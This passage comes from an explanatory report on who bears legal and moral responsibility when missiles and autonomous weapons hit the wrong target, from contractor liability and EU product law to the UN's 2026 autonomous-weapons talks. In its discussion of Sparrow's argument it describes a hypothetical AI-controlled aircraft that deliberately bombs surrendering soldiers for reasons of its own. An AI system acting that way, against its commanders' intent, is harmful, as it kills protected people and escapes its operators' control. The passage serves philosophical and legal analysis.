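| Search gate in the approved design | 1,500 metres around the barge | 500 metres | 1,500 metres |
| Search gate in the missile | 1,500 metres | 1,500 metres, because the factory loaded a wrong value | 1,500 metres |
| What the developer told the navy | The seeker may choose a boat inside the gate | The same | The seeker chose the barge in every trial |
| Boyle's conditions | All met | Conformity fails | Warning fails |
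| Likely result | The defence blocks the suit | The suit can go ahead | The suit can go ahead |

The navy knew the danger of the approved design and may have wanted a wide gate to avoid losing track of a moving ship. The crew might still have a claim against the government if range staff broke a fixed safety rule, such as an order to clear the area before firing.

With the factory error, the crew can also show that the fault caused the accident, because a 500-metre gate would have excluded their boat. If the boat had been only 400 metres from the barge, the correct gate would have included it too. The developer would then lose the contractor defence but could still win, because the accident might have happened even without its mistake.

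For the concealed result, suppose the developer ran 40 trials with a boat near the barge and the seeker chose the boat in 6 of them, or 15%. The developer reported only the 34 trials without a failure. From those, the navy would calculate a 95% upper bound of about 8.4% on the rate of wrong lock-ons, well below the 15% the developer had seen. The navy might have kept the boat farther away if it had known about the other 6 trials.

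The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer that never tested its seeker with a boat nearby would have nothing to disclose. The buyer can close this gap with a contract that requires those trials and the results of every attempt. In any of the three versions, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege over the seeker, and the crew might never learn which version was true.

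### Fraud cases

A developer that hides a bad test result may also face a fraud case, though the government is the victim in such a case. The judge in the Maverick case reasoned that families do not need to sue, because the government can end a bad contractor's contracts or prosecute it.

The government prosecuted one supplier. In 1994 Lucas Aul, a company in New York state that made electronic units for launching missiles, pleaded guilty to submitting falsified test results. Employees had falsely recorded that units had passed vibration, severe weather and electrical tests. The company agreed to pay $12 million in fines, restitution and costs, about 22% of its $54 million contract.

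Carol Bentzlin, the widow of one of the marines, suspected that such a unit had caused the accident. The company told the Los Angeles Times that none of its units was on the aircraft involved. The investigators had not examined how the marines died, and the survivors had no role in the proceedings. The prosecution led to punishment for the false records, but it could not provide the inquiry the families had sought through their own suit.

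The False Claims Act, a US law, lets a private person sue a contractor for defrauding the government and keep a share of any money recovered. Nira Schwartz, an engineer, used it in 1996 against her former employer, TRW, which was developing sensor software for a missile interceptor, a weapon meant to destroy nuclear warheads in space. Schwartz alleged that TRW had exaggerated how well the software could tell a warhead from the decoys around it.

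The dispute came to centre on a flight test in June 1997. The sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys and recorded their infrared signals, with no attempt to hit them. TRW and Boeing, the main contractor, later reported that the software had picked out the warhead when engineers ran it on the recorded data.

GAO reviewed the test in 2002 and found that the sensor had often detected objects where there were none. The reported success relied on about a third of the signals collected, and TRW had also cut the software's reference data to match that third. In a real attack, nobody could pick out the best third of the data afterwards, so the result was poor evidence that the software would work in flight.

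But GAO also found that the contractors had disclosed these limits to the government in reports and briefings by April 1998. That makes fraud harder to prove, because a contractor that accurately describes a weak test has not made a false claim. The Justice Department declined to join the suit, and the court dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets, so no judge or jury decided whether TRW had deceived anyone. The Pentagon had meanwhile chosen a rival interceptor from Raytheon.

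False statements were also the main charge in the failed prosecution over the Sergeant York competition, but the alleged statements were about costs, not the gun's performance.

### The Danish Harpoon and criminal charges

After an accidental launch, prosecutors tend to charge the people who were operating the weapon. On September 6, 1982, the Danish frigate *Peder Skram* accidentally launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile, which flew about 34 kilometres and exploded among holiday cottages at Lumsås, on the island of Zealand. The blast and fire destroyed four cottages and damaged more than a hundred other buildings, but nobody was hurt.

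According to the usual account, prosecutors charged the officer responsible for the missile system with negligence and the case ended in an acquittal, though the verdict is less well documented than the launch. The central issue in such a case is whether the missile could have fired even if the officer had followed the procedure. If it could, the fault lies with the launch system or with whoever wrote the procedure, and punishing the officer would leave other crews in the same danger.

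In Taiwan, prosecutors charged crew members of the ship that fired a missile into a fishing boat in 2016. Crew members are easier to charge than designers because a prosecutor can identify the person who left a switch in the wrong position, whereas a design that lets one switch launch a live missile is usually the work of many people over several years. To convict a designer, the prosecutor would normally have to show that a particular person knew of the danger, or should have known, and did nothing. A concealed test report could be evidence of this.

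### European product liability from December 2026

The European Union's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence.

The directive appears to cover weapons. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no exception for military products. It excludes nuclear accidents and free open-source software supplied outside a business. This interpretation rests on the wording alone, because courts have yet to apply the directive.

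A weapon could be defective under the directive even though it is supposed to be dangerous. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the crew of a support boat can expect a missile aimed at a barge not to follow them. A court can presume a defect if the weapon's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the crew to prove one and they show that one is likely.

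The directive has no equivalent of the Boyle defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a navy's specification is probably a contract term rather than a legal requirement. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. If the developer's software update makes the seeker worse, the developer remains liable for the new defect.

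Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, injury and some damage to property. The injured crew of a fishing boat could seek compensation for their injuries, but not for the boat if they used it only for work.

Secrecy could still be an obstacle. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but EU treaties allow a government to withhold information that it considers essential to its security. A judge would then have to decide whether to presume a defect when the defence ministry had ordered the developer not to disclose the evidence. The rules would also probably not cover a drone shipped directly from a European factory to Ukraine, because nobody would have placed it on the EU market.

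## State responsibility, treaty talks and the responsibility gap

If a missile under test hits a foreign fishing boat and the crew's lawsuit fails because the evidence is secret, their government can still make a claim against the state that fired it. Such claims follow the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as established law. A claim has three parts:

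1. Attribution: the conduct has to count as the state's own. Whatever soldiers do on duty counts, even if they disobey orders.
2. Breach: the conduct has to violate an obligation that the state had at the time.
3. Reparation: the state has to restore what it can, pay for the rest and, where money is not enough, acknowledge the wrong or apologise.

Attribution is usually straightforward for strikes by an autonomous weapon. The weapon has no legal standing of its own, so its strikes count as acts of the forces that launched it.

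A state may have to pay even if nobody can prove who deployed the weapon. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

### A test in peacetime

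The laws of war do not apply to a peacetime test, so a claim has to rely on other duties. States must respect one another's territory. At sea, they must use their freedoms with "due regard" for the interests of others, and aviation rules require them to coordinate dangerous activities with air traffic authorities.

A missile that crosses a border can violate another state's sovereignty even if nobody meant to launch it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that came down in Pakistan without hurting anyone. India expressed regret and later dismissed three air force officers, but refused Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation.

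Due regard is a duty of care, so a claimant has to show that the organisers should have done more. The Ukrainian organisers of the exercise that destroyed Flight 1812 closed an area smaller than the missile's rated range, which looks careless. But the airliner was probably beyond that range, so even closing all of it would not have been enough. Russia would have had to argue that Ukraine had a duty to close an area beyond the rated range, or at least to warn airlines better. No international court considered these arguments, and Ukraine paid the families without accepting legal responsibility.

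### An attack in war

In war, attackers must aim only at military targets, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and call off an attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians. What is feasible depends on what the attackers could have known, so many lawyers think that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law. Others argue that a state breaks the law whenever its forces attack civilians, whatever those forces believed.

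An honest mistake about a target can still be unreasonable. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The judges thought the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. That mistake did not excuse Russia, because they found no proper effort to verify the target.

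An autonomous weapon makes it harder to say who was mistaken. A missile crew that takes an airliner for a bomber has a false belief about that aircraft, but a commander who sends a drone to search among 500 look-alikes has no belief about any particular one. If the commander knows that the software misidentifies 1% of them as targets, the commander should expect five wrong hits, and calling them a mistake would be misleading. A lawyer would have to ask whether the commander could limit the weapon's effects and whether the expected harm was excessive.

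The commander could more plausibly plead a mistake if thorough tests had shown a false alarm rate of 0.01% and the real rate turned out to be 1%. Whether the mistake was reasonable would depend on how good the tests were, including whether the testers used the kinds of civilian vehicle found in that area.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A developer's error in writing software does not normally count as an act of the state. But if soldiers fire the weapon, the state is responsible for the strike, whoever caused the fault. It can then try to recover any compensation it has paid by claiming against the developer under their contract.

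Attribution becomes more important when a company's own engineers launch the weapon:

- If the law gives the company public powers, such as guarding a border, the state answers for how its staff use them.
- If officers direct or control the particular trial, the engineers' conduct counts as the state's.
- If the company tests its own product on its own account, the conduct is private. State ownership of the company does not change this by itself.

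Even in a private test, the state may have broken a duty of its own, for example by licensing the trial without requiring the company to clear the area. A government can also become responsible for private conduct by endorsing it afterwards.

These rules determine which state owes reparation, but not whether any person deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody would if the weapon were sufficiently independent.

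### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn in 2004. Three years later Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow's main example is an aircraft controlled by an AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The AI has not misidentified them. It has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument goes as follows:

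1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer is not a fair candidate. If the programmer warned the military about the weapon's limits, the military accepted the risk. And a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things its programmer could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
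3. The commander is not a fair candidate either. The commander orders the weapon into battle but does not choose its targets, and the more independent the weapon is, the less control the commander has.
4. The machine cannot take responsibility, because that would require the ability to be punished. Punishment requires the ability to suffer, which such a machine would lack.
5. No candidates remain, so using the weapon is wrong.

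The argument does not cover most of the weapons in the accidents described earlier. An S-200 missile, for example, makes no choices that would surprise its designers. The argument applies better to a drone whose developers cannot explain why its neural network selected one vehicle over another, although such a drone still has no reasons of its own in Sparrow's sense.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the main question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. People accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, if engineers and regulators kept the risk low enough. On this view, if a weapon endangers civilians less than soldiers would, it can be acceptable even when nobody is at fault for some of the deaths it causes. Sparrow could reply that a bridge, unlike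 an autonomous weapon, does not select whom it kills. Victims' families might also object that they never agreed to the risk and got no benefit from the weapon.

### Careless developers and commanders

The second premise understates programmers' responsibility. A developer can be reckless or negligent without predicting a particular wrong hit. Suppose a company trains its software on tanks photographed in one field and never checks whether the software has learned to recognise the grass rather than the tanks. Researchers have published work on that danger, so missing it would be negligent, and knowing about it but saying nothing would be reckless.

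But a responsibility gap can remain even when the developer is careful. Suppose the developer ran 3,000 independent trials without a wrong hit and reported them accurately. The failure rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, so 10,000 uses could produce up to about 10 wrong hits. It would be unfair to blame the developer for those if the military had the figures and chose to use the weapon anyway.

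Responsibility then passes to the commander, and here Sparrow's third premise has a weakness. Nobody has to launch a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. An officer who releases one near a town is to blame for taking that risk, much as a driver is to blame for taking a car with untested brakes onto a busy road, so unpredictability would be a reason to blame the commander more.

This works only if the commander had a real choice and honest information. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not have that information, and the psychologist John Hawley blamed, among others, the organisations that had developed and tested the system.

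That case differs from Sparrow's because several people and offices had each done something wrong, although each share was small and none alone caused the deaths. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that militaries can divide responsibility among everyone in the chain of command who contributed. In practice, militaries would have to record who set the false alarm rate, who saw the test results and who approved the weapon for a particular area.

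International law holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. This rule is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon because a machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with committing a crime by launching the weapon.

A state that broke a rule is responsible even if no individual is to blame. Victims can then get compensation, though no individual wrongdoer is identified. If the weapon hit the wrong target because of an honest and reasonable mistake in war, the state may owe nothing.

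### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a way to close this last gap. In domestic law, a factory owner may have to compensate an injured neighbour without having committed a crime. Crootof's *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) argues for similar liability between states. If an autonomous weapon sank a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, no one would be guilty of a war crime, but the state that used the weapon would have to pay compensation.

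The 2016 proposal concerned serious violations of the laws of war. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts too, whatever weapon caused it. Families would no longer have to prove that a commander's mistake was unreasonable.

States have accepted liability without fault for another dangerous technology. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. That promise cost states little because falling satellites rarely hurt anyone, whereas paying for every civilian death in a war could cost them billions.

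Supporters expect the payments to make militaries more careful. Suppose a drone kills an average of one bystander every 20 flights. At $200,000 per death, the amount Ukraine paid for each victim of Flight 1812, the payments would add an average of $10,000 to the cost of each flight. An army that flies 10,000 missions would save $50 million by halving the number of deaths, and that money could pay for a lot of testing.

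A rich state might simply pay the $10,000, though, and treat civilian deaths as a running cost. There are other objections:

- If only autonomous weapons carried this liability, armies might switch to human-operated weapons that kill more civilians. Covering all weapons, as Crootof now proposes, avoids this but makes the scheme more expensive and harder for states to accept.
- An enemy that keeps its troops among civilians would increase the attacker's bill. The scheme would need a rule for dividing the cost.
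- Families would still have to show whose weapon caused the death. The team that sent ten quadcopters towards Bakhmut could hardly have shown that even for the soldiers it meant to kill.

A treaty could address the first two, which are problems of design. The third is harder to solve without the weapon's records, and the attacker may be the only one who has them. Payment also does not answer Sparrow's objection, because a state that pays without admitting fault has not told the family that anyone did wrong.

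### Could a programmer commit a war crime?

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events", so carelessness is not enough. For war crimes under Additional Protocol I, a court for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

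The clearest case would be a programmer who secretly trains a drone to attack ambulances. The soldiers who launch it may be innocent, but the Rome Statute also covers people who commit a crime through somebody else. If the soldiers know the drone will attack ambulances and want it to, the programmer could instead be guilty of helping them.

A programmer who only knows about a high error rate is harder to convict. Suppose a drone mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for targets and attacks each one it mistakes. If it passes 500 civilian lorries, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%. A prosecutor could say that the programmer knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the crime of attacking civilians requires someone to direct an attack against them, and that the programmer wanted the drone to find tanks. A separate crime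 covers attacks that the attacker knows will do clearly excessive harm to civilians, but the programmer would need to know enough about the planned attack to weigh that harm against its military value.

Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict and a developer may have finished the code years before the war began. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack examine this problem in *Mind the Gap* (2014). One answer is that the crime takes place at the time of the attack, when the earlier programming has its effect. But the programmer must also have had the required knowledge and intent, which is difficult to prove if nobody knew when the code was written where the weapon would be used or against whom. A developer who keeps sending updates during the war has a weaker defence, especially after seeing reports of strikes on the wrong targets.

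Courts have convicted suppliers before. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps during the war and he knew that it was killing people there. Neither wartime supply nor such knowledge counts against a developer whose seeker confuses vans with tanks, unless the developer learned of the errors and carried on.

### Whom people blame

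Survey experiments suggest that people still blame someone when an autonomous weapon causes harm, and sometimes blame the machine too. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh had participants read about missions with bad outcomes, such as civilian casualties. Participants still held military and political leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, but also blamed its designers and programmers.

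Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Sparrow's example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), they report that participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and blamed the humans less when such a weapon was involved. A jury that blames the weapon may therefore treat the officer who launched it more leniently.

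People are less comfortable judging machines than these averages suggest. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, described a choice between launching a strike that might kill a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable morally judging an AI that had to decide, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. More than 80% of those who did judge thought the human or machine should launch. The experiment was about a hard choice, so it does not show whom people would blame if the drone hit the wrong house.

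These results don't refute Sparrow, because he asks whom it is fair to blame. Survey participants also read a short description in which the facts are clear. After a real strike, the developer, the army and the government would each give a different account.

### What the UN drafts asked for

For over a decade, governments have discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding.

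The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states should test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including with realistic simulations, and make sure that operators understand their limits. States should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets, and provide clear controls, instructions and training to reduce unintended engagements. The draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and required states to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war.

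An accident like the downing of Flight 1812 might have fallen outside that last duty, because the laws of war do not apply to a peacetime exercise. The draft also set no error rate and gave victims no right to see the results of an investigation.

By July 2026 the testing provisions were stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft that called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The committee wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon,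 but a tank remains a military object. The rule would therefore reduce wrong hits caused by outdated information, but it would not help if the software mistook a tractor for a tank.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report in September 2026, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the report. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, or to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, Russia and the United States also forced the group to drop a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

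The later draft also dropped a paragraph that had called on states not to make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations rejected "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

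These deletions remove much of what would have applied to developers. Traceability, for example, means being able to reconstruct why a weapon chose its target, which investigators of the Patriot shootdowns and the Zaporizhzhia strike badly needed to do. According to the chair, some delegations objected that such terms had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. The group could have answered that objection by defining the terms.

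The report kept a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. It also includes an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, based on what the system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the designers' purpose does not matter. Like the Pentagon, the group distinguishes between a particular formation that a person has selected and a class of targets from which the machine chooses.

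The description could cover a lot of equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that it includes components "operating together" and no longer requires them to be functionally integrated. A sensor network that sometimes supplies targets to a drone might therefore count as part of the weapon and need a legal review under Article 36. That would be useful when the network's data causes the drone to hit the wrong target, but Sari doubts that all the states intended the description to reach that far.

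### Where states stand

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the parties, which would be enough to win a vote but is not enough when decisions require consensus.

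The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions several governments took at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and said that more discussion would settle nothing. Britain and China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty.

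Türkiye agreed to the report only on the understanding that it creates no new legal duties. It added that the text does not require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping these from competitors. But investigators would need the code and the training images to find out whether a drone had learned to recognise grass, so a future agreement would at least have to give them confidential access.

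Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban and other binding rules, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, a view close to Sparrow's. In another statement (2026), it asked states to turn the testing provisions into legal obligations.

### The November review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account and appeared in a newsletter that favours a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, its supporters gave up one element after another to try to win over Russia and the United States.

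At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 a.m. all of these had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from Russia and the United States. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

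The talks can therefore continue, and could still produce a binding protocol if no party objects. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties.
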